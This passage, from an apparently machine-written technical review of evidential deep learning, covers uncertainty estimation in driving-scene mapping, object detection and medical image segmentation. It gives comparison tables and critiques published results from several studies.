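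Other systems use uncertainty to decide what goes into the map, whereas the benchmark only reports it alongside the map. *Generating Evidential BEV Maps in Continuous Driving Space* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presents GevBEV, a system for vehicles that share what they perceive by radio. It represents the surroundings as a set of points, each with a Gaussian distribution that spreads its evidence over the nearby ground. Any location can then have its own Dirichlet distribution, without a fixed grid.

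Yuan and colleagues report that GevBEV produced better maps than earlier methods on both simulated driving and real recordings. Sharing whole maps would take a lot of bandwidth, so GevBEV uses the learned uncertainty to select the most important information to send. This cut the average amount of data by 87 per cent with only a slight drop in performance. The reduction shows that the uncertainty helps to choose what to transmit, which is an easier task than recognising an unfamiliar object. A poor choice reduces accuracy somewhat, but the receiving car still has its own sensors.

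NRSeg, a BEV segmentation method from 2025, uses evidential learning to cope with imperfect training data. Some of this data consists of synthetic street images from a generative model, which do not always match their map labels. The network predicts ordinary class probabilities and a Dirichlet distribution in parallel, which is meant to make it less sensitive to these mismatches. The uncertainty therefore affects the map through training.

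In off-road driving, segmentation networks often confuse grass, bushes, mud and rock. Off-road vehicles' semantic maps accumulate labelled points over time and spread each label to nearby cells, giving less weight to cells farther away. In 2024 Kim, Seo and Min added evidential uncertainty to this process, so that confident labels count for more than doubtful ones. Suppose two distant views label a bush as rock with weight 0.2 each, and one close view labels it correctly with weight 0.9. The map then shows a bush, whereas a majority vote would have shown a rock.

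E2-BKI, from 2025, extends the idea by grouping noisy points into ellipsoids that follow the shape of the terrain. Both papers report more accurate maps in off-road tests. But the weighting helps only if wrong labels have higher uncertainty than right ones. If the network confidently mistakes deep water for a flat track, the weighting makes that mistake harder to correct with later views.

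## Detecting objects

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. In a camera image, a box is a rectangle around the object. A 3D detector also gives the object's position on the road, its size and its heading, so a planner can calculate how much room to leave for a cyclist.

A detector can recognise a car but draw its box in the wrong place, so the box needs its own measure of uncertainty. Testers usually count a box as correct if its IoU with the true box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. For a car 100 pixels wide, a box of the right size placed 30 pixels too far to one side has an IoU of 0.54 and counts as correct. If the box is 35 pixels off, the IoU is 0.48 and it counts as an error.

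Background is an even bigger problem in object detection than in segmentation. CenterNet, a widely used camera detector, finds objects by scoring every cell of a coarse grid as a possible object centre. On KITTI images the grid has 96 × 320 cells, so an image with ten cars has about 3,000 background cells for every car centre.

A missed object has no box to attach an uncertainty to, so an error AUROC calculated over the detector's boxes leaves it out. Rejecting uncertain boxes can add to the misses. If the system drops a correct but uncertain detection of a pedestrian, the planner can't account for the pedestrian. Keeping the box and leaving more space around it would be safer, but this requires an uncertainty in pixels or metres.

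The usual accuracy score is average precision (AP). It ranks a class's boxes by confidence and averages the share of correct ones over all levels of recall, the share of real objects found. mAP is the mean AP over classes, and mAP50 is mAP with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

### Two ways to express doubt about a box

Amini, Schwarting, Soleimany and Rus published the first approach, deep evidential regression, in 2020. When a network predicts a car's width, for example, the method treats the labelled width as a draw from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The network outputs four numbers that describe a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution over that mean and variance. γ is the predicted width, v measures how much evidence supports it, and α and β describe the noise. The method uses the expected noise variance, β/(α − 1), as its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and the variance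 of the mean, β/(v(α − 1)), as its estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

With γ = 80 pixels, v = 4, α = 3 and β = 50, the standard deviation is 5 pixels for the noise and 2.5 pixels for the mean. The loss combines the likelihood of the label with a penalty, |y − γ| × (2v + α), where y is the true width. Like the KL term in classification, the penalty discourages evidence for wrong predictions.

The labels cannot determine how the uncertainty divides into these two parts. In the likelihood, v and β appear only in the combination β(1 + v)/v. Changing v to 1 and β to 31.25 leaves this combination at 62.5, so the new values fit every possible label exactly as well as the old ones. The total spread stays at 5.6 pixels, but both standard deviations are now 4.0. The penalty is lower for the smaller v, so the penalty's weight influences how much of the network's estimated uncertainty is epistemic.

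The second approach divides the possible positions into bins. YOLOv8, a popular fast detector, predicts the distance from a reference point to each edge of a box as softmax probabilities over 16 bins. *Ev-YOLO* (Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues, 2026) replaces that softmax with Dirichlet evidence, so each edge has a vacuity of 16/S. The predicted position is still the average of the bin numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If an edge lies at 5.3, the loss rewards evidence for bins 5 and 6, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 respectively.

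Of the two distributions, only the Dirichlet yields belief masses, because it covers a finite list of alternatives, each of which can receive a share of belief while the remainder stays unassigned. A Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution describes spread along a continuous range, and none of its four parameters is a share of belief. A planner can use its uncertainty in pixels, but software can't apply Dempster's rule to it to combine two sensors' estimates of the same edge.

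A drawback of the bins is that the prior count of one in each pulls every predicted edge towards the middle of the range. Suppose an edge belongs in bin 3 and the network assigns 48 units of evidence to that bin and none to the others. Then S is 64, the vacuity is 0.25, and the predicted position is 4.1. At a vacuity of 0.5, it would be 5.3. Ev-YOLO keeps YOLOv8's overlap loss, which acts on the finished box and can train the network to compensate on familiar images. But if evidence drops on unfamiliar images, the predicted edges will shift towards the middle.

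### Learning from a few object centres

*EvCenterNet* (Nallapareddy, Sirohi and colleagues, 2023) makes both outputs of CenterNet evidential. The network outputs evidence for and against an object centre for each class and grid cell, and Normal-Inverse-Gamma parameters for the width and height of each box.

They had to change the loss because background cells far outnumber centre cells. In an image with ten cars, their weighting makes each centre cell count about ten times as much as a background cell, but the background still has almost 300 times the total weight of the centre cells. They therefore used a focal loss on the background cells, which concentrates on false alarms, and another loss that concentrates on the most uncertain predictions. Removing the class weighting cut AP for cars from 87.3 to 76.4 per cent. As in road segmentation, the KL weight rose only to 0.06.

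Nallapareddy and colleagues trained the networks on KITTI and then ran them without further tuning on two other driving datasets, BDD100K and nuImages. They compared EvCenterNet with plain CenterNet, MC dropout with five passes, an ensemble of five networks, and their own reimplementation of CertainNet, which compares internal features with a learned centre for each class. The KITTI columns show AP at medium difficulty, and all accuracy values are percentages.

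| | KITTI, car | KITTI, pedestrian | BDD100K, car | BDD100K, pedestrian | nuImages, car | nuImages, pedestrian | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterNet | 87.3 | 61.1 | 27.6 | 16.5 | 35.1 | 14.6 | 20.6 |
| MC dropout | 87.6 | 51.4 | 29.3 | 13.1 | 42.8 | 19.6 | 4.2 |
| Ensemble | 89.5 | 64.6 | 30.0 | 18.5 | 38.6 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| CertainNet | 88.3 | 66.5 | 30.8 | 19.2 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 16.2 |
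| EvCenterNet | 88.0 | 66.0 | 33.4 | 23.3 | 46.5 | 26.3 | 18.7 |

EvCenterNet kept more of its accuracy than the other detectors on both foreign datasets. This may be due to its different output head, which has three layers of 3D convolutions, rather than to evidential learning. Using one layer instead of three lowered AP for cars on KITTI by more than ten points, so the head alone could account for much of the difference from CenterNet.

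Nallapareddy and colleagues scored the uncertainty estimates only on KITTI. The ensemble had the best-calibrated confidence, with an ECE of 1.7 per cent against 4.5 for EvCenterNet and 5.8 for CenterNet. EvCenterNet scored highest on a measure of how well the uncertainty fits the box's position and size, at 92.6 against 88.8 for MC dropout and 82.4 for the ensemble. For BDD100K and nuImages, they show example images. Some badly drawn boxes rightly have a high variance, but in one image the network misses a distant pedestrian.

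### Evidence for and against in every map cell

Durasov, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) studied missed objects directly in *Uncertainty Estimation for 3D Object Detection via Evidential Learning*. The team, from the Swiss university EPFL and the chip maker NVIDIA, used 3D detectors that look for object centres on a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map.

For every cell and class, their output layer produces a value α for the presence of an object centre and a value β for its absence. Both values are softplus outputs plus one. The probability of a centre is α/(α + β), and the uncertainty is 1/(α + β), which is half the vacuity. Each class has its own α and β, so a cell of empty road can have strong evidence against cars, pedestrians and cyclists at the same time.

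The loss is the expected cross-entropy multiplied by focal weights, which again reduce the influence of easy background cells. A second factor reduces the penalty for predicting a high probability close to a true centre, because such a prediction is only slightly misplaced. Durasov and colleagues set the KL weight to 0.0001.

They applied this to FocalFormer3D, using LiDAR alone or LiDAR with cameras, and to DeformFormer3D, using LiDAR. They compared it with softmax-style entropy, MC dropout, deep ensembles and three more efficient kinds of ensemble that share most of their weights: BatchEnsemble, Masksembles and Packed-Ensembles. All the sampling methods use five samples. The table gives AUROC for two of the tests, with the best of the three weight-sharing ensembles in each row.

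| Test and detector | Entropy | MC dropout | Deep ensemble | Best cheaper ensemble | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes, FocalFormer, LiDAR | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Unfamiliar scenes, FocalFormer, LiDAR and cameras | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Unfamiliar scenes, DeformFormer, LiDAR | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Poor boxes, FocalFormer, LiDAR | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
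| Poor boxes, FocalFormer, LiDAR and cameras | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Poor boxes, DeformFormer, LiDAR | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The paper's abstract reports average improvements of 10 to 20 per cent, but its introduction gives 8, 7 and 5 per cent for the three tests. In the printed values, the evidential detector's average AUROC is higher than the strongest baseline's by 0.09 for unfamiliar scenes and 0.05 for poor boxes.

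For the first test, Durasov and colleagues trained on nuScenes and treated scenes from Waymo, another company's driving dataset, as unfamiliar. They averaged the uncertainty over all cells and classes to get one score per scene. The test should be easy, because Waymo has different roads and a different LiDAR with a different range. Counting the laser returns in each scan would probably separate the two datasets better than an AUROC of 0.63. With DeformFormer, the deep ensemble did better than the evidential network. The test doesn't show whether the uncertainty is higher where the detector makes mistakes on Waymo.

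The other tests use familiar nuScenes data. A predicted box counts as poor if its IoU with the true box is below 0.3, and each predicted box's score is the lowest uncertainty inside it. This score is weak at identifying poor boxes, with an average AUROC of 0.62. The uncertainty describes the evidence for an object centre, so a planner can't use it to estimate how many metres off the box might be.

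### Looking for missed objects

To find missed objects, Durasov and colleagues trained a second output layer on the cells that the detector ignores, those with a probability below 5 per cent. The layer receives each cell's internal features, probability and uncertainty, and proposes the 15 places in each scene where the detector most likely missed an object. A proposal counts as correct if a missed object lies within 2 metres of it, or within 4 metres under a more lenient criterion.

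| Average over detectors and distances | Correct proposals | Missed objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 8.0% | 3.8% |
| MC dropout | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 8.1% | 3.8% |
| Masksembles | 10.7% | 5.2% |
| Evidential | 15.2% | 7.4% |

The entropy row is roughly a control, because entropy adds no information to a probability that the layer already receives. Evidential uncertainty roughly doubled the share of missed objects that the layer found, but from a very low base. The highest share was 11 per cent, with FocalFormer on LiDAR and the 4-metre limit. The limit of 15 proposals per scene partly explains why the shares are so low. At a precision of 15 per cent, the proposals include about two missed objects per scene, which implies that the detector misses about thirty. Even if every proposal were correct, the layer would find only half of them. Some baseline values look like copying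 errors, since the Packed-Ensembles results are identical for two detectors.

The prior counts limit how high the uncertainty can be in these cells. A cell with no evidence has α = β = 1 and a probability of 0.5, so the detector would not ignore it. Because α is at least 1, a probability below 5 per cent requires α + β to exceed 20, which puts the vacuity below 0.10. Every cell that the detector ignores therefore has substantial evidence against an object. The second layer can detect differences within that narrow range, but a vacuity threshold that suits image classification would never flag a missed object in these cells.

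### Choosing which labels to check

Labelling 3D boxes by hand is expensive, so developers sometimes train a detector on a few labelled scenes and use its output as labels for the rest. Durasov and colleagues used their uncertainty estimates to choose which of these automatic labels a person should correct. They divided a budget of 30,000 boxes equally among unfamiliar scenes, doubtful boxes and suspected misses.

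In the "checked" version, the first detector starts with 1,000 fewer labelled scenes to offset the correction budget, so both automatic versions use about the same amount of human work. The table gives mAP on nuScenes in per cent.

| Detector | Labelled scenes | Human labels only | With unchecked automatic labels | With checked automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FocalFormer, LiDAR | 10,000 | 58.81 | 59.42 | 59.64 |
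| FocalFormer, LiDAR | 20,000 | 62.99 | 63.21 | 63.98 |
| FocalFormer, LiDAR and cameras | 10,000 | 66.64 | 67.67 | 67.97 |
| FocalFormer, LiDAR and cameras | 20,000 | 69.66 | 69.75 | 70.02 |
| DeformFormer, LiDAR | 10,000 | 58.47 | 60.91 | 61.15 |
| DeformFormer, LiDAR | 20,000 | 64.29 | 61.00 | 61.51 |

Checking the automatic labels added 0.2 to 0.8 points in every row. The 1 per cent gain in the abstract is relative, rounded up from 0.8 per cent for the best detector. With DeformFormer and 20,000 scenes, training on the human labels alone worked better than adding automatic labels.

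This is still a sensible use for a weak uncertainty score, because a mistake wastes some of an annotator's time rather than causing a car to fail to detect a pedestrian. *Uncertainty-Guided Data Curation for 3D Object Detection*, by the same seven researchers, takes this further. It appears in CVF's proceedings of *DataMFM* (2026), a workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR.

### A detector from KITTI in other cities and bad weather

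Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues tested box uncertainty under a real change of data. They trained Ev-YOLO and an ordinary YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8, on 6,481 KITTI images. They ran both unchanged on 1,000 other KITTI images, on nuScenes and on MUSES, a dataset with severe weather. They scored only cars and pedestrians, and counted a box as an error if its IoU was below 0.5.

| | KITTI | MUSES | nuScenes |
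|---|---|---|---|
| mAP50, YOLOv8n (%) | 90.95 | 6.05 | 17.80 |
| mAP50, Ev-YOLO (%) | 86.30 | 6.70 | 17.32 |
| Error AUROC, YOLOv8n, box entropy | 0.791 | 0.828 | 0.885 |
| Error AUROC, Ev-YOLO, box entropy | 0.944 | 0.982 | 0.979 |
| Error AUROC, Ev-YOLO, box vacuity | 0.931 | 0.953 | 0.935 |
| ECE, YOLOv8n (%) | 3.35 | 15.39 | 18.82 |
| ECE, Ev-YOLO (%) | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

On all three datasets, Ev-YOLO's box entropy ranked its errors much better than YOLOv8n's did, and the advantage held under two large shifts in the data. This result is stronger than any from EvCenterNet or the Waymo test because it evaluates the uncertainty on the detector's own mistakes in data unlike its training data.

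Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues also argue that the rise in AUROC is consistent with uncertainty that grows under unfamiliar conditions. But YOLOv8n's AUROC rose too, by about as much on MUSES and by far more on nuScenes. The errors themselves may have become easier to recognise. On KITTI, many errors are probably boxes that narrowly miss the IoU threshold and look much like correct ones, while in fog or snow a detector may draw boxes around nothing.

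Vacuity, the separate measure of missing evidence, did worse than entropy on every dataset, and its score on nuScenes was barely better than on KITTI. An ordinary detector can also supply entropy, so the benefit seems to come from how evidential training changes the bin probabilities, and vacuity added nothing to error detection. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation by the loss may explain part of the gain. The KL term made box training collapse at full strength, so they capped its weight at 0.1.

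The comparison leaves out the simplest baseline, the class confidence that YOLOv8 already uses to rank boxes. Both networks also share a single random seed, so the size of the advantage could change with another training run. The ECE of 0.12 per cent is less impressive than it looks because, together with an mAP50 of 6.7, it suggests that most of the boxes in the calculation are wrong and have a confidence near zero. Having many such boxes would also make a high AUROC easier to reach. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues treat the calibration result only as supporting evidence, because their detector is slightly underconfident and that lowers its ECE.

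Even a near-perfect ranking would not make this detector usable on MUSES, for the same reason as in the hospital's new scanner example. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 boxes are right, and a threshold accepts 93 per cent of the right ones and 7 per cent of the wrong ones, which fits an AUROC of 0.98. Then 63 of the 156 accepted boxes are wrong, and the threshold cannot recover the cars and pedestrians that the detector missed.

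Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues added increasing noise to KITTI images and measured the box uncertainty wherever the labels marked an object, including objects the detector missed. The uncertainty rose steadily as mAP50 fell. A vehicle on the road would not have labels for locating these objects, but the result shows that evidence for a box declines as the image degrades. The class uncertainty was less robust to the noise.

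### Whether the level of uncertainty rises

How well a fixed threshold works depends on the level of the uncertainty as well as the ranking, but the results for Ev-YOLO on MUSES and nuScenes do not include its average uncertainty. Ordinary detectors differ widely in how much their uncertainty rises on unfamiliar images. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) covers detectors trained on photographs and tested on COCO-O, which contains the same kinds of object in six other styles. On images of tattoos, the accuracy of Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, fell by about 76 per cent and its entropy nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57. The entropy of YOLOv8x, a larger relative of Ev-YOLO's base network, hardly changed even when its detection performance fell sharply, so a threshold chosen on photographs would have accepted most of its errors.

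In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) estimate uncertainty without evidential outputs. Their 3D detectors represent each candidate object as a vector of 256 numbers. After training, they fit a density model to the vectors of correctly detected training objects, so that a vector unlike any of these gets a low density. The system then uses the density to adjust both the class confidence and the variance of the box, whereas ordinary temperature scaling applies the same correction to every object.

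Beemelmanns and colleagues report better calibration than standard methods for a camera detector and a LiDAR detector, on familiar and corrupted nuScenes data. They also check whether intervals around the predicted position contain the true position as often as they should. If a detector gives 90 per cent intervals for 1,000 cars, about 900 should contain the car's true position. Evidential box regression needs this test too, because AUROC depends only on how the boxes are ranked by uncertainty, not on whether the predicted spread is 10 centimetres or 10 metres. The test uses only boxes that match a real object, so it still excludes false alarms and misses.

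### Adding a second sensor

In Durasov and colleagues' tests of FocalFormer, evidential uncertainty detected unfamiliar scenes better when cameras were added to the LiDAR, with AUROC rising from 0.63 to 0.77, but it ranked poor boxes slightly worse, falling from 0.63 to 0.61. The share of the detector's missed objects that it found within the 2-metre limit also fell, from 7.4 to 4.6 per cent. The camera version is the more accurate detector, so the objects it still misses may be harder to find.

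In that design, one network merges the sensor data before it detects anything. *Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Fusion for Multi-Modal Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Zhao and Cheng, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, instead proposes late fusion, which combines the outputs of separate detectors. Belief masses suit late fusion because a detector with little evidence about an object can leave most of its belief unassigned and have little influence on the result.

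Late fusion also has to interpret missing boxes. If the LiDAR detector finds a pedestrian and the camera detector does not, the pavement may be empty or glare may have obscured the camera's view. Counting the missing box as evidence of absence could delete a real pedestrian, while ignoring it would let every LiDAR false alarm through. The boxes alone aren't enough to tell the two cases apart, so the camera detector would also have to pass on its evidence for locations without boxes, as the cell-by-cell map of Durasov and colleagues does.

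## Segmenting organs and lesions

The evidential method used for road scenes also works without changes on medical images, where the network labels the pixels of a photograph or the voxels (3D pixels) of a CT or MRI scan. But medical data differ from road data in ways that affect what the evidence can show.

Most of these networks distinguish only two classes, such as tumour and background, or a few more, so the prior count of one per class has little effect. In the road example, 100 units of evidence for one of twenty classes gave a probability of 0.84. With two classes, the same evidence gives 0.99.

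The targets are often tiny. In a scan that may hold two million voxels, a round lesion 10 voxels across contains about 520, almost half of them in its outermost layer. If a network draws the outline one voxel too tight on every side, the Dice score is 0.68. The same mistake on an organ 50 voxels across gives 0.94. Errors at the edge therefore largely determine the score for small lesions, and the image is also least clear there.

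In their review, Zou and colleagues separate uncertainty about where a region ends from uncertainty about what the region is. Almost every scan has some uncertainty about boundaries, so a map that only traces the outline of each organ gives a radiologist little information. Experts also draw the same edge differently, but the training label often records only one version. *Principle-Guided Supervision for Interpretable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one response, Abutalip and colleagues' EDUE method, which trains a model's uncertainty to match the disagreement between several annotators. EDUE needs scans outlined by several experts, which are expensive to produce.

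### A U-Net with an evidential output

Researchers usually start with a U-Net. It shrinks the scan in several steps to capture the surroundings of each voxel, then enlarges it again, copying fine detail from the shrinking half of the network to the enlarging half. They make it evidential in the same way as a network for road scenes.

The loss usually combines a Dice term with the KL term and either the squared error or the expected cross-entropy. The Dice term, in its simplest form one minus the Dice score, trains the network on the outline as a whole and gives small targets more weight, much as the Lovász loss did for pedestrians. A network that misses the 520-voxel lesion entirely still labels more than 99.9 per cent of the voxels correctly, but its Dice score is zero.

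Tan, Wang and Mcbeth (2024), in *Uncertainty-Error correlations in Evidential Deep Learning models for biomedical segmentation*, trained models with the squared error and the KL term but no Dice term. The uncertainty tracked the errors well, but with many settings the outlines were markedly worse than those of an ordinary U-Net. Adding a Dice term fixed this. They cube the Dice score before subtracting it from one, which almost doubles the gradient for an outline with a Dice score of 0.8, compared with using the uncubed score, and makes it much smaller for a very poor outline.

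The Dice term can't replace the other two because it depends on the class probabilities, which are the same for α = (30, 10) and α = (3, 1). The network learns how much evidence to output from the other two terms. Researchers weight the KL term very differently. Tan and colleagues chose 0.20, the DEviS system described below uses 0.02, and some studies raise the weight to 1 over the first 20 passes through the data.

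### Brain tumours, livers and skin lesions under added noise

*TBraTS* (2022) applied evidential outputs to BraTS 2019, a collection of MRI scans of brain tumours, and tested them on scans with added Gaussian noise. Li, Nan, Del Ser and Yang published a region-based evidential method for brain tumours the same year, also to make segmentation more robust. According to Tan and colleagues, neither study showed directly that the uncertainty was higher where the network was wrong.

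Zou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Medical Image Segmentation by utilizing Evidential Calibrated Uncertainty*, extended TBraTS into DEviS. It can sit on top of most segmentation networks, and it adds a calibration term to the loss. For a voxel that the network gets right, the term is

−β Σₖ bₖ log(1 − u),

and for a voxel that it gets wrong,

−(1 − β) Σₖ (1 − bₖ) log u,

where bₖ is the belief in class k and u is the vacuity. Leaving the weights aside, with two classes a wrong voxel costs 3.15 if its vacuity is 0.05 and 1.04 if its vacuity is 0.5. A right voxel costs 0.05 and 0.35. So the term rewards the network for being certain when right and uncertain when wrong.

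The weight β grows from 0.01 at the start of training to 0.1 halfway through and 1 at the end, which shifts the penalty from confident mistakes to needless doubt. By the last pass, the penalty on confident mistakes has disappeared, and only the lightly weighted KL term still discourages them. Because the beliefs sum to 1 − u, the penalty on a correctly classified voxel falls as its vacuity rises above 0.63, so this penalty can't pull such a voxel back towards certainty.

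Zou and colleagues tested DEviS on skin photographs, CT scans of livers and brain scans from BraTS 2019. They degraded the test images with noise, blur and masked patches, so every shift in this part of the study is artificial. The table shows results for the liver and brain scans, each at one noise level. Every method uses a U-Net or a variant of it. The Probabilistic U-Net samples several plausible outlines for each scan, and test-time augmentation runs one network on altered copies of the scan.

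| | Liver Dice, clean | Liver Dice, noise | Liver ECE, noise (%) | Tumour Dice, clean | Tumour Dice, noise | Tumour ECE, noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.856 | 0.603 | 7.7 | 0.857 | 0.709 | 2.1 |
| MC dropout | 0.874 | 0.607 | 9.3 | 0.825 | 0.662 | 1.0 |
| Probabilistic U-Net | 0.938 | 0.690 | 8.6 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 1.4 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.827 | 0.536 | 10.1 | 0.841 | 0.682 | 1.1 |
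| TBraTS | | | | 0.848 | 0.698 | 1.0 |
| DEviS | 0.933 | 0.800 | 4.7 | 0.850 | 0.718 | 0.9 |

On noisy liver images, DEviS was clearly the most accurate and the best calibrated. But the ensemble already trailed it by almost eight points on clean images, where an ensemble should be at least as accurate as a single network. This suggests that the baselines had a weaker loss function or less tuning, which may also explain some of the gap under noise.

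On brain tumours the differences are small. The comparison with TBraTS comes closest to isolating the effect of the calibration term, which seems to raise Dice by two points under noise and improve calibration by about a tenth of a point. The choice of underlying network mattered more. Under the same noise, DEviS scored a Dice of 0.803 with an Attention U-Net but only 0.636 with nnU-Net, a widely used self-configuring U-Net. The nnU-Net version had a lower Dice than every baseline in the table except the Probabilistic U-Net, and its ECE of 1.9 per cent was worse than all but the ensemble's.

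Zou and colleagues also report uncertainty-error overlap, the Dice score between the voxels above an uncertainty threshold and the wrongly labelled voxels. On clean livers it almost duplicates the ordinary Dice score for every method, although it ought to be the most useful number in the study. The two scores are 0.856 and 0.858 for the ensemble, 0.938 and 0.941 for the Probabilistic U-Net, and 0.933 and 0.935 for DEviS. A later study by another group measured an overlap of only 0.27 for DEviS on heart scans. The values in the 2023 study probably reflect the accuracy of the outlines more than the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

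On brain scans, DEviS took 1.8 seconds and the ensemble took 1,627, about 900 times as long. But the ensemble needed only 5.5 times as many arithmetic operations, so something other than the number of passes must have slowed it down.

### Filtering out poor images

DEviS also includes a filter that rejects a whole image if its average uncertainty over the segmented region exceeds a threshold. Zou and colleagues define confidence as exp(−uncertainty) and set the threshold to the average uncertainty of the validation image whose accuracy and confidence differ most. A single unusual image can therefore determine how strict the filter is. If that image has an accuracy of 50% but an uncertainty of only 0.05, the threshold is 0.05 and the filter rejects nearly every image.

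Zou and colleagues tested the filter on FIVES, a set of retinal photographs in which the network has to trace the blood vessels. They trained on 300 good photographs and tested on 159 good ones and 141 with poor lighting, blur or low contrast. The defects were real, but all the photographs came from the same collection. The filter kept 153 of the good photographs and 61 (43 per cent) of the poor ones, which raised the share of good photographs from 53 to 71 per cent. A clinic could use the filter to reduce the number of poor photographs that reach a doctor, but it could not assume that every photograph that passes is good.

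Another test changed both the hospital and the disease. The training data were retinal cross-sections of 25 people at Johns Hopkins, and the unfamiliar data came from 10 people at Duke with diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina. Zou and colleagues report clearly different uncertainty for the two groups, and the filter removed the Duke scans. The result is encouraging at best, because the test had only five familiar cases and ten unfamiliar ones. It also doesn't show whether the difference in uncertainty came from the swelling or from how Duke records its images.

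### Weighing PET against CT

Patients with lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, often have a PET scan and a CT scan together. PET shows how active the tissue is, and CT shows the anatomy. A network that combines them needs a way to determine how much weight to give each scan.

Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2021), in *Evidential segmentation of 3D PET/CT images*, used belief functions, the formalism behind evidential occupancy grids, to produce an outline and an uncertainty map. They tested the method on 173 patients with a common form of lymphoma and report better results than earlier methods. *Lymphoma segmentation from 3D PET-CT images using a deep evidential network* (2022) pursues the same idea, on the grounds that limits in the scans and labels make these outlines especially uncertain.

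The two scans can also go through separate networks. In *Deep PET/CT fusion with Dempster-Shafer theory for lymphoma segmentation*, Huang, Denœux and colleagues (2021) trained one network on each type of scan and merged their outputs with Dempster's rule. They added a loss term that rewards agreement between the two outlines. The Dice score was 0.726 on scans from several centres, which is a more varied test than scans from one hospital but an easier one than scans from a centre absent from training.

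*Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023) describes a network that learns an explicit reliability coefficient for each type of scan and each class, whereas the discounting used for occupancy grids applies one factor to a whole sensor. The coefficients for CT were 0.86 for background and 0.98 for lymphoma, and those for PET were higher. The higher PET values fit medical knowledge, because active tumours stand out on PET. They also fit a test on one type of scan at a time, in which networks using only PET did better than those using only CT.

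A doctor can check such a coefficient, unlike most parts of a neural network. But it describes how reliable PET was across the training patients, so it stays the same if one patient moves during the scan and the PET image blurs. The system then depends on the PET network to output less evidence for that patient.

### Whether uncertainty marks the errors on familiar scans

Tan and colleagues made the direct comparison they found missing from earlier work. They trained 2D U-Nets on single slices from two public sets of MRI scans, one for outlining the left atrium of the heart and one for the prostate. The baselines were the entropy of an ordinary softmax U-Net, MC dropout with 30 passes and an ensemble of five networks.

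They computed three uncertainties from each evidential output. One is vacuity. The other two are variances that the Dirichlet implies for a pixel:

aleatoric = αₖ(S − αₖ) / (S(S + 1)), epistemic = αₖ(S − αₖ) / (S²(S + 1)).

The epistemic value is the aleatoric value divided by S, so vacuity equals K times the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric. A pixel with α = (28, 2) and another with α = (15, 15) both have a vacuity of 0.07. The aleatoric value is 0.06 for the first pixel and 0.24 for the second, and the epistemic value also quadruples, from 0.002 to 0.008. This "epistemic" uncertainty therefore rises when the evidence conflicts, even if the amount of evidence stays the same.

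Each row of the table shows the best of the three evidential measures. The pixel correlation relates each pixel's uncertainty to whether the pixel is right or wrong. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference, over all uncertainty thresholds, between the shares of wrong and right pixels that exceed the threshold. The slice correlation relates a slice's average uncertainty to its Dice score, so a strongly negative value is good.

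| | Evidential | Softmax entropy | MC dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, Dice | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Prostate, pixel correlation | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Prostate, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Prostate, slice correlation | −0.45 | −0.44 | −0.53 | −0.62 |
| Heart, Dice | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Heart, pixel correlation | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
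| Heart, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Heart, slice correlation | −0.80 | −0.72 | −0.77 | −0.79 |

The evidential network was best at locating its errors within a slice, with no loss of accuracy. Its Kolmogorov–Smirnov value of 0.94 implies an error AUROC of at least 0.94, while the ensemble's value of 0.68 implies one of at most 0.95. This is good evidence that the uncertainty map can show someone which part of an outline needs correcting.

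For choosing which slices to check, though, the evidential network had no real advantage on the heart and did clearly worse than the ensemble on the prostate. The ensemble's class probabilities also fitted the labels better on both organs. Deciding which patients to flag depends heavily on how a system turns an uncertainty map into a score for the whole patient, which complicates the rejection threshold.

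Softmax entropy may have performed poorly partly because of how the network was trained. Tan and colleagues trained the ordinary U-Net with a Dice loss alone, which does not penalize a confident mistake on a single voxel the way cross-entropy or squared error would. The network can then give probabilities close to 0 or 1, and so almost no entropy, even where it is wrong. A softmax network trained with cross-entropy as well would have been a fairer comparison. Most pixels in a slice are also easy background, so an uncertainty measure that is high along every edge would score well.

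The test data were a held-out fifth of the same collections, so this study involved no shift in scanner, hospital or disease. Tan and colleagues count the data in slices and don't state whether they kept all of each patient's slices on the same side of the split.

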